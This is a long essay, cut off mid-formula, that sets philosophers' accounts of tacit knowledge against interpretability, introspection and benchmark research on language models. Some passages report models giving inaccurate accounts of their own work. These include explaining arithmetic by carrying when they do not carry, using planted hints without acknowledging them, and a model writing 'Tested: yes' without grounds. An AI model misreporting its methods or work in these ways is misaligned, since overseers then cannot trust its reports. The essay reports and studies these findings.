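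The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the most important units into types of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell more on sums that the heuristic should help with than on others. Even on those sums, it fell from 95 per cent by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other heuristics still made the right answer more likely. Switching off the units relevant to a particular sum reduced accuracy far more. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

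The sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant units than those it got right, but these units added less to the score of the right answer. The researchers had expected the model to fail on sums that too few heuristics covered. The way the model goes wrong differs from that of a person who learned subtraction at school, who may slip when carrying a digit. It also differs from whatever method a model may describe when someone asks how it got the answer.

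By the definition used here, these heuristics count as rules, so the model follows a great many small rules but no rule of subtraction. Each heuristic has a condition and a conclusion, like a rule in an expert system, and each is represented in the network and affects what it does. Nikankin and colleagues also describe the mechanism as a combination of many memorised rules.

Dreyfus would have recognized the special cases here, which he and his brother identified with know-how. But the brothers denied that know-how consists of procedural rules, and each of these cases looks very much like one. Simon thought that experts rely on rules of thumb, so he would have been comfortable with the individual heuristics, but less comfortable with the way they combine. Hundreds of units influence the answer at once and can outweigh one another, much like Smolensky's soft constraints, and no program searches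 for the rule that applies. Some units also fail to respond to sums that they should cover. Smolensky's view fits subtraction in Llama3-8B much better than it fits modular addition.

Other findings suggest that the bag of heuristics has some order. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models solve arithmetic digit by digit, with separate groups of units for different digits. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) argues that a model shares a representation of number between different operations, though Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important units for each operation were unique to it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also finds heuristics outside arithmetic proper, when models compare quantities given in units.

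### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a better test of Dreyfus's account, because he claimed that a master sees the right move without working it out. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, contains a network that proposes moves for a position in a single pass, before the program does any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Erik Jenner and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of calculation inside this network, even though it seems to offer intuition without calculation.

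The researchers used puzzles with one best line of play. The network handles each square of the board separately for part of its work, so they could disturb its activity one square at a time. Disturbing the activity for squares involved in the player's later moves had unusually large effects on the network's choice of first move. Some components carried information from the squares of future moves back to the squares of earlier ones. A simple program that read only the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead 92 per cent of the time.

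In a follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found traces of moves up to seven ahead and of more than one possible line of play. The effect varied greatly between positions. Jenner and colleagues had also chosen positions where looking ahead helps, so neither study shows how much of the network's ordinary play depends on it. Much of that play may well rest on heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues mention that other researchers found that a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello, another board game, relies on many heuristics.

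Leela's network does something like looking ahead, even though it produces its output in a single pass. This makes it more plausible that grandmasters calculate without noticing, but a finding about a network cannot show that people do.

### Predicting planets without Newton

A network can also be extremely good at a task that has a famous rule and show no sign of having learned it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. Newton's law explains all such paths with a single formula for the force between two bodies:

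F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To test whether the network used anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further to predict forces. This should have been easy if it had already been using the law, but it did badly. They also had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The resulting formula made no physical sense, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different one. They concluded that the network behaves as if it relied on task-specific heuristics.

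The network's predictions fit Newton's law closely, but it does not seem to use the law to make them. So a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, even when that law is simple.

The conclusion about heuristics is less secure. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton, and his rules don't involve forces. A network that used a compact rule like Kepler's would also have struggled to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network could learn next, which is good evidence about the rule it lacked. Showing what it had instead would require a study of its circuits, like the one of modular addition.

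### When training produces a rule

Researchers have found the clearest rules in small networks trained on a single, closed task under pressure to keep their weights small. That pressure penalises memorising, and one compact method covers every case. A language model's training data contains subtraction only in scattered examples among everything else people write about, and a set of rough heuristics that is usually right may lower the model's loss almost as much as an exact method would. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from the point in training where it first became good at arithmetic. Heuristics already accounted for most of its performance at that point, and the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics had replaced, or of anything like the sudden simplification seen in grokking.

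This explanation is plausible, but the cases can't confirm it because they differ in several ways at once, including the size of the network, how numbers are input, how varied the training is, and the task. *Convergent Evolution* isolates one of these factors, how numbers are split into tokens, and changing that alone changed which features emerged.

The choice of task also biases what researchers find. Nanda and colleagues could recognise sines and cosines because mathematicians already knew them. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of heuristic by looking for patterns people can identify. The 9 per cent of important units they could not classify showed no clear pattern. A network might follow a rule in terms nobody has thought of, and its units would then look as meaningless as most of Hinton's units did to the Dreyfus brothers.

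Budding distinguishes two kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is tacit only because reading it out of a network takes a great deal of work, as was true of the trigonometric circuit until somebody did that work. The second consists of structures that might guide a network although no description in human concepts could ever capture them. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) asks what moves the boundary between tacit and explicit in a system whose every operation is open to inspection. For trained networks, better tools and more patience are part of the answer, but nobody knows how far they will move the boundary.

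Circuit studies have not yet looked far into the skills Dreyfus cared about most. No study has found a circuit that explains how a language model writes a tactful letter of condolence or picks out what matters in a long conversation. The model may use a few compact rules for these tasks, millions of heuristics, or something that fits neither description.

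## Whether a system can say how it does what it does

Tracing a network's circuits is slow, and asking a chatbot how it reached an answer is much quicker. The builders of expert systems also relied on asking experts how they worked, and Dreyfus thought this was why their systems failed. He held that experts who have to state their rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. The instructor pilots did this when they described an order for scanning the instruments that their own eyes did not follow.

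Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, find the same problem in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet, how he recognises piety, and gets only examples instead of a standard. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, suggested to experts the rules they seemed to be using. They agreed, but added that anyone who saw enough cases would find that the rules weren't true. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". He believed that experts still used the rules but did so automatically, as people do when they tie a shoelace, while Dreyfus believed that experts no longer used them. Both explanations fit an expert who can't state her rules, and Feigenbaum could not look inside her to see which was right. Researchers can look inside a network and compare what they find with its own description of its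 method.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, released in 2024. They built a substitute network that imitates the model using 30 million features, many of which respond to something people can name. They traced which features led to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

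When Haiku completes "36+59=", two paths run side by side:

- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 feed into one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds into "the sum is near 92".
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 feed into one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds into "the sum ends in 5".

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer. The last-digit path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do, but neither path carries a 1.

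The feature for 6 plus 9 also helps with text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature influences the model's output rather than just correlating with it.

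The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced how it produced 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before. According to the researchers, Haiku learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, whose writers had mostly learned to carry at school.

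This is one example, and the method has limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. The question was also ambiguous, because "how did you get that?" can be a request to justify an answer. People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments from the 1970s by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused those choices.

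Haiku resembles Dreyfus's expert in that its explanation is a beginner's rule it does not use. But the pilots had once learned their rule in order to fly, and there is no sign that Haiku ever added by carrying. Haiku's real method consists of rules that link conditions to conclusions, much like the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from its wrong explanation that it adds without rules, and a carpenter's failure to state rules is equally weak evidence that she has none.

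### Learning to state a rule

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports an early test of whether models can describe their own behaviour. The researchers chose simple rules, such as whether a string of five words contains "lizard", and gave models strings labelled true or false by each rule. The models had to label new strings and then state the rule. To check that a model was using the intended rule, the researchers altered the strings in odd ways, such as by replacing "cat" with "gato". On the rules that each model applied best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time and GPT-3 did so 7 per cent of the time.

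The researchers then trained GPT-3 until it labelled strings with more than 90 per cent accuracy on ten of the rules. They asked it for the rule 200 times, and it never gave a correct answer. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten rules.

GPT-3 could do something that it could not describe. GPT-4's success in stating the rule does not show that it was describing its own method, because it could have worked out the rule from the labelled examples in the prompt, as any reader could.

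Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, removed the examples. Following a design from an earlier study by Plunkett and colleagues, they trained models to make choices for a hundred fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines. Each character had hidden weights, p, for five attributes such as noise and price. The right choice was the option with the higher utility:

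U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅

Here each x is the option's value for an attribute, rescaled from 0 to 1. The weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense, and the training data showed only which option each character preferred. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model what the weights were and compared its answers with the weights that its choices implied.

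After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones. The model's descriptions of its preferences matched its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model could by then describe its preferences, although nobody had trained it to.

Dreyfus's learner starts by following a rule she can state, but she can't put her eventual skill into words. This model instead became better at describing its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model's preferences were stored in a different place. A network processes text in layers, and whatever mechanism puts preferences into words can use only what earlier layers supply. In the later version of the model, the preferences seemed to sit five or six layers earlier than before. The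 researchers then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller, 40-layer model, and it described its preferences much better than when they trained every layer.

So a model may be unable to state what it has learned because of where the learning is stored, even if words could express it. Dreyfus did not consider this kind of tacit knowledge. His expert has nothing that could be put into rules, whereas these models had learned a weighted sum of five named attributes.

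For the same reason, the experiment can't show that a model could describe a skill such as writing a tactful letter, for which nobody has a list of attributes. Not every model learned to describe its preferences, either. Of the Qwen3 models that the researchers trained in full, only the largest, with 32 billion weights, showed the late improvement. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights learned to choose well, but they tended to describe the opposite of what they did.

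### Whether the descriptions come from looking inward

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without inspecting how it produces that behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), point out that a model might do this by simulating its response to the situation and reporting the result. Similarly, a driver can predict that she would brake at a certain bend by imagining the bend, without knowing how she judges her speed.

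Models seem to have no special access to their own knowledge of grammar, the subject on which Quine had wondered what a speaker has implicitly in mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

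Other researchers change something inside a model and test whether it can detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes altering the internal activity of Claude models by adding a pattern that represents a concept. The models sometimes reported that something unusual had happened, and occasionally named the concept. Lindsey accepts that models can still misdescribe how they calculate.

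Singh and colleagues suspected that such models detect only that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without anyone tampering with its internal activity. Four open models often classified these trials as tampering, even when the instructions explained the difference. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which are not available outside Anthropic. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to Lindsey's view, and presents evidence that disturbances inside a model cause its reports about them.

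Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, got a more negative result from eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. None did better than chance when asked whether anything had changed in their computation. The probability that a model scored a real change higher than a sham one averaged 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet a simple statistical classifier using the same internal activity could tell real changes from shams with 75 per cent accuracy in one model and 96 per cent in another. A third model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but with lower confidence when there had been a real change.

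The models therefore contained the information, but their answers did not reflect it. Training could correct this, since a model that Ferrara trained to report such changes identified all 100 real changes and all 100 sham ones. Larger models may do better without this training. But a system that notices interference may still be unable to explain a skill, just as a carpenter can tell that someone has bumped her elbow without being able to say how she swings a hammer.

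### Stating a rule and failing to apply it

Ryle's student could recite a rule of inference but could not see what followed from it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in models. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised the mistake.

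The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit one. They called the failure rate on these tasks the potemkin rate, after the fake villages of Russian legend. It averaged 0.40 for both producing and editing examples.

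The rate for recognising examples was 0.55, which means the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives the wrong answer half the time, so the researchers doubled the share of errors to make 1 mean guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. An examiner can test whether a student understands haikus by asking for a definition, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and those who do usually can't define them. If models misunderstand in other ways, a good definition is much weaker evidence of understanding. The argument is sound, but the researchers used examples rather than scores from people to show that humans who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, and plenty of economics students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one.

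The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. In one test, a model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later had to classify it. On a scale where 1 again means guessing, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03, which is nearly perfect consistency, and GPT-4o scored 0.64. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded those answers. Here o3-mini scored 0.66 and GPT-4o 0.46. All these models are now old, and the results are weak evidence about the gap in current ones.

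A definition may have no connection with what a model does next. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, examined a case where the connection should be close, because the model works out what to do immediately before acting. Google's Gemma 2 27B had to earn as much as it could by pressing buttons with different average rewards. The researchers told it to use a standard method, known as UCB, which favours buttons that have paid well or that it has seldom tried. In one common version, each button's score is

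score = average reward + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n is how many of them were on that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, one button has paid an average of 0.5 over 12 presses and another has paid 0.3 over two. Their scores are 1.00 and 1.52, so the method recommends the second button, which might turn out to be better than it looks. It ranks untried buttons above both.

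Gemma identified the button with the highest score 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of these cases (the paper's introduction gives 64), it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Ryle argued that people show that they know a rule by what they do with it. By that standard, Gemma knew how to calculate the scores but did not know the method. However, when the researchers made the model try every button once at the start, its results came close to those of the method itself, so it was bad at exploring rather than at acting on its conclusions in general. Schmied and colleagues report that training by reward narrows the gap, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the largest model and trained two smaller ones.

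### When written reasoning makes a model worse

Developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Dreyfus thought that deliberating about a skill makes an expert worse at it, at least for a while, and some experiments on golfers and footballers support him. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking makes people do worse. Writing out their reasoning made the models do worse fairly consistently on three of the six.

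One task was to learn an artificial grammar. Each model was given 15 strings of letters that a hidden set of rules had produced, then judged whether a new string followed the same rules. People can learn to do this without being able to say how. GPT-4o was right 87.5 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 64.4 per cent when it reasoned first. Most of the other models also did worse with reasoning, though usually by much less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better. Liu and colleagues also report a drop of 36 percentage points for o1-preview, but they measured it against GPT-4o because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning.

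On another task, models saw a face and then had to pick it out from five similar ones. All six models did worse when they reasoned in words, although for one the difference could have been due to chance.

The remaining task is the closest to Dreyfus's concerns, because it involved a rule with exceptions. Models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated rounds of feedback. One feature gave the right answer for eight of the ten, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed about three rounds to get all ten right when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it needed more than twelve on average, and often it never got past eight. It kept looking for a general rule and neglected the particular cases, as a novice might.

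But reasoning did no harm when the researchers told the models to match licence plates. Without that instruction, the models had reasoned their way to the wrong rule. Remembering individual vehicles is also not what Dreyfus meant by expertise, since he and his brother had abandoned the idea that experts rely on stored cases.

On the other three tasks, reasoning affected models differently from people. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at spotting the contradiction. GPT-4o became much better at it with written reasoning, rising from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent on one set of sentences. Reasoning also mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features, which people find hard to keep in mind. In the third task, models were shown a cup of water and an empty cup of another shape, and had to judge how much water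 the empty one would need for both to start to spill at the same tilt. Reasoning made no clear difference. People judge this better by imagining the movement than by putting it into words, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could not imagine it.

Written reasoning helps a lot in some areas and not at all in others. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites a finding by Sprague and colleagues that the gains are concentrated in mathematical and symbolic tasks. Reasoning still hurts some more recent models on other tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the letters in a string, Qwen3.6-27B did better with reasoning off than on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls.

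These losses do not match Dreyfus's distinction between intuition and calculation. *BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning sometimes led models to abandon a correct first answer about everyday physics. Dreyfus would have expected that, because he thought people know how solids and liquids behave without having any principles of physics. But reasoning helped the same models understand what people mean in social situations, which he considered just as intuitive. On questions about what other people believe or intend, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was correlated with failure and that limiting its length helped. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar experiment and reports that reasoning can weaken some automatic associations, so in that case the first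 response was the worse one.

Written reasoning is also a poor analogy for a golfer's attention to her swing. Each word a model writes gives it another pass through the network and a place to keep intermediate results, so it may do better because it has computed more. The text also doesn't have to describe what produced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions experiments in which researchers planted hints in the prompt. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge them in their reasoning.

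Most of the people in the original experiments were beginners, which further weakens the analogy with experts. No participant could already be skilled in a grammar that psychologists had just made up, and Dreyfus thought beginners needed rules. Liu and colleagues' results fit a simpler explanation, that some tasks are poorly suited to words, however skilled the person or model is. Testing Dreyfus's claim would mean following a model as it improves at one task, to see whether reasoning that helped at first later gets in the way.

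Schmied and colleagues came close to doing this with their buttons. They trained a small model by reward, with and without written reasoning. The model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that reasoned in writing, so practice had not made the reasoning unnecessary. But a model trained on examples of the UCB method's choices performed about as well as the method, whether or not the examples included written calculations. A model could therefore learn to act as the rule recommends without writing the rule out, if it had an expert to copy.

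## What tests scored by explicit rules catch and miss

A chess rating measures skill by a fixed rule that contains nothing about how to play. After each game, the Elo system updates a player's rating:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the player's result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the result the two players' ratings predicted, and K is a constant, say 20. If the ratings predicted 0.64, a win adds 7.2 points and a loss subtracts 12.8. The formula would rank grandmasters correctly whether or not Dreyfus was right that no rules guide their choice of moves, so a rating can't show how they choose them.

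Tests based on rules can detect know-how where the result is easy to check. To claim otherwise is to confuse a rule for scoring a result with a rule for producing it. High-jump officials check whether the bar stays up, so they could credit Dick Fosbury's backward jump even though nobody had that technique in mind when writing the rules.

The claim is more plausible for work such as a research proposal, or code that other people will have to maintain. Criteria written in advance may leave out something that matters, such as the racehorse's allergy in Dreyfus's example, or require something that doesn't. Evaluators have run into both problems, but bad criteria don't show that nobody could write better ones.

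### Unit tests, format checks and rubrics

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Research Update* (2025) includes a typical programming task, which is to write a function that extracts part of a string of text and treats each emoji as one character. This is harder than it sounds, because a computer may store a single emoji, such as a picture of a family, as several characters joined together. The programmer who originally did the task wrote 26 test cases. One checks that the function returns "hel" for the first three letters of "hello". Another checks that it can extract the pizza from a string containing a tulip, a pizza slice and a pointing hand.

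A programmer's function goes through the text and copies the characters it needs. An AI agent's function for the same task first lists where each character ends, then makes a single cut. Any method that returns the right strings passes the unit tests, so they aren't biased towards the programmer's method. But relying on them means assuming that the chosen inputs cover the important cases and that only the output matters.

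Programs can also check whether a model followed instructions about the form of its answer. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) had models write commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. One set of house rules required a first line beginning with a label such as "feat:" or "fix:", a line rating the risk as low, medium or high, and a line stating whether anyone had tested the change. A program can reliably check whether each line is there, but not whether it is true. In one example, a model wrote "Tested: yes" although the request didn't mention testing.

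Even so, these rigid formatting checks were enough to detect that the models were copying an example more than applying a list of rules. Seven models followed 93 to 99 per cent of the rules when they had one set, but only 61 to 62 per cent of each set's rules when they had two sets for the same job. Often a model followed every rule found only in one set and dropped every rule found only in the other, even though these rules did not conflict. The worked example at the end of each set caused most of this. When the researchers ended both sets with an example that followed all the rules, the six models they tested did this in only 1 to 15 per cent of outputs.

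When a simple program can't check the work, evaluators often write a rubric and have another model apply it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) scores long answers to scientific questions automatically, using guidance written by experts. This assumes that the experts can put into words what makes an answer good, and that the grading model applies their guidance as they would.

### Scoring how well an agent follows a procedure

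*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to test whether AI agents follow written procedures. Many agents now come with a library of documents that explain how to do particular jobs. These documents are called skills, but I will call them guides to avoid confusion. The agent sees only a guide's name and a short description before deciding whether to open it. A guide might require that a server limit requests per user rather than per internet address. A program checks the agent's actions and files where it can. Otherwise, a grading model answers yes-or-no questions one at a time, based on what the agent did rather than what it said it would do.

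The score for each attempt is

SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B)

Here g is 1 if the agent opened the guide and 0 if it didn't, C is the weighted share of the required steps it completed, and B is the weighted share of the guide's prohibitions it obeyed. An agent that opens the guide, completes 60 per cent of the steps and breaks no prohibition scores 0.72, but it would score 0 if it did the same without opening the guide.

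The test therefore measures something closer to a novice's obedience to rules than to an expert's skill. The researchers also removed any requirement that a strong model would meet without the guide, so most of the remaining requirements are specific to that guide. An expert who used a better method would lose marks. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether an agent will do as a company asks, but a low score isn't evidence of poor know-how.

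Han and colleagues tested eight models on 177 tasks, using two software setups. GPT-5.5 had the best average score, 0.613. It opened the right guide 97 per cent of the time but carried out only about 63 per cent of the required steps. In the same setup, three other models opened the right guide on only about a third of the tasks, but when they did, they followed it nearly as well as the leaders. They resemble Ryle's chess player, who had the maxims but could not tell when to apply them. In the other setup, all three opened the guide about twice as often, so their low rate in the first was not a fixed limit on what they could recognise.

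The models followed guides for concrete tasks, such as processing files, more closely than guides for open-ended ones, such as business analysis. Dreyfus would have expected this, though a grader may also find it harder to tell when an agent has carried out an open-ended step.

In a separate comparison, Han and colleagues matched 779 attempts in which a model had opened the guide with attempts by the same model at the same task without any guides. Models that scored above about 0.5 for following the guide tended to complete more of the task than they did without one, while those that scored lower tended to complete less. The researchers think that half-following a procedure commits the model to a tool or format that it then fails to use properly. That is plausible, but the models weren't assigned to follow guides well or badly, so the pattern may instead arise because some guides are harder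 to follow and also less useful.

The researchers also gave six models 53 tasks that were close to a guide's subject but didn't need its procedure. The models that followed guides best tended to open them more often when they weren't needed. Dreyfus thought that knowing when not to follow a rule was part of expertise. An evaluator can test for some of that with fixed criteria, but only by including tasks on which following the rule is a mistake.

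### Code that passes the tests

The people who run a software project may not want an AI agent's code even when it passes every test. In the 2025 study, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none could be added to the projects without changes.

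Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had faults in formatting or similar details. One didn't do its main job correctly, and the tests had missed this. The staff estimated that fixing the four would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the whole job, so the agent's work was useful but unfinished.

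METR presents its study as a comparison between automatic scoring and holistic judgement, but its reviewers also worked through a list of five kinds of fault. Most of the faults they found could be put on a checklist, and programmers already use software to check formatting. The study shows that the tests left out things people cared about and could describe, but not that good code has a quality no criteria can capture.

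METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a better test of judgement. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from twelve projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or an AI wrote each one.

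The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, but others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the bug.

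Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI-written change as a good human one. The 0.68 is also uncertain, because it is based on only 47 changes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.80. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and try again. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be a different size now. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

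### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI used AI agents to look for faulty tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each task that an initial filter had flagged, and they judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken overall.

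Some tests required details of one particular fix that the instructions had never mentioned, so they failed code that met every instruction. Programmers had written these tests alongside bug fixes to check whether those fixes worked, and had no reason to allow for every other way of fixing the bug.

Other tests in the same benchmark were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. Some of those passes may be incomplete work, and some may be lucky guesses about unstated requirements. Broken tests can therefore raise or lower the overall score, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount is not enough to correct it.

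How often tests reject good work depends on how carefully people have checked the tests. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed some of the changes that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found valid ones for only one of 27 problems. People had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests, but OpenAI reports that it still had fundamental flaws, so METR's small sample is only weak evidence that the benchmark's tests rarely reject good work.

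### When an expert has to judge

Some evaluators rely on holistic judgement instead of written criteria. In GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a person's, without knowing which is which.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities. This is one employer's standard, but it is further evidence that leading the benchmarks doesn't guarantee work an expert would accept.

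METR has also added tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities in AI research are growing and becoming harder to measure.

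Evaluators of biological risks have a related problem, because much laboratory skill is tacit and a written exam may miss it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that tries to get closer to practice by measuring how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out by itself. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its builders thought to include. Most of the scientists who built Collins's laser may not have known that the length of a wire mattered, so they might have left it out of a simulation.

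In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) turned expert judgement into a test that a computer can mark. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. The model being tested has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

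The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. The lowest score was about 41 per cent. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

A model can go wrong by looking for an explicit criterion. Each proposal answered a question, and the models often focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on pairs that answered the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

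*TASTE* has a fixed answer key, although the researchers whose preferences it records didn't have to reduce them to rules. Fixed scoring can therefore test for tacit judgement if experts have already judged the items. It can't do this for a new proposal, so METR's staff had to read each evaluation that the models designed. The claim that rule-scored tests miss know-how is strongest for such new work, where experts can recognise quality but can't say in advance what it will consist of.

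### How often experts agree

Experts don't always agree on quality. In the *TASTE* study, researchers' preferences between proposals agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussion, and guessing would give 50. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68 per cent only for judgements that a researcher was strongly confident about after discussion, and the benchmark's 77 per cent also depends on choosing pairs with a large difference in score. Most of the researchers' judgements were therefore too unreliable to use as an answer key. The researchers also had only six months to four years of experience in AI safety, well short of the ten years Montero expects of an expert.

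Conference reviewers do somewhat better. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) examines reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one submission to another, a second reviewer agreed 61 per cent of the time.

That sounds worse than it may be. Suppose that one submission really is better, and that each reviewer independently picks it with probability q. The two agree if both are right or both are wrong:

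agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives these values:

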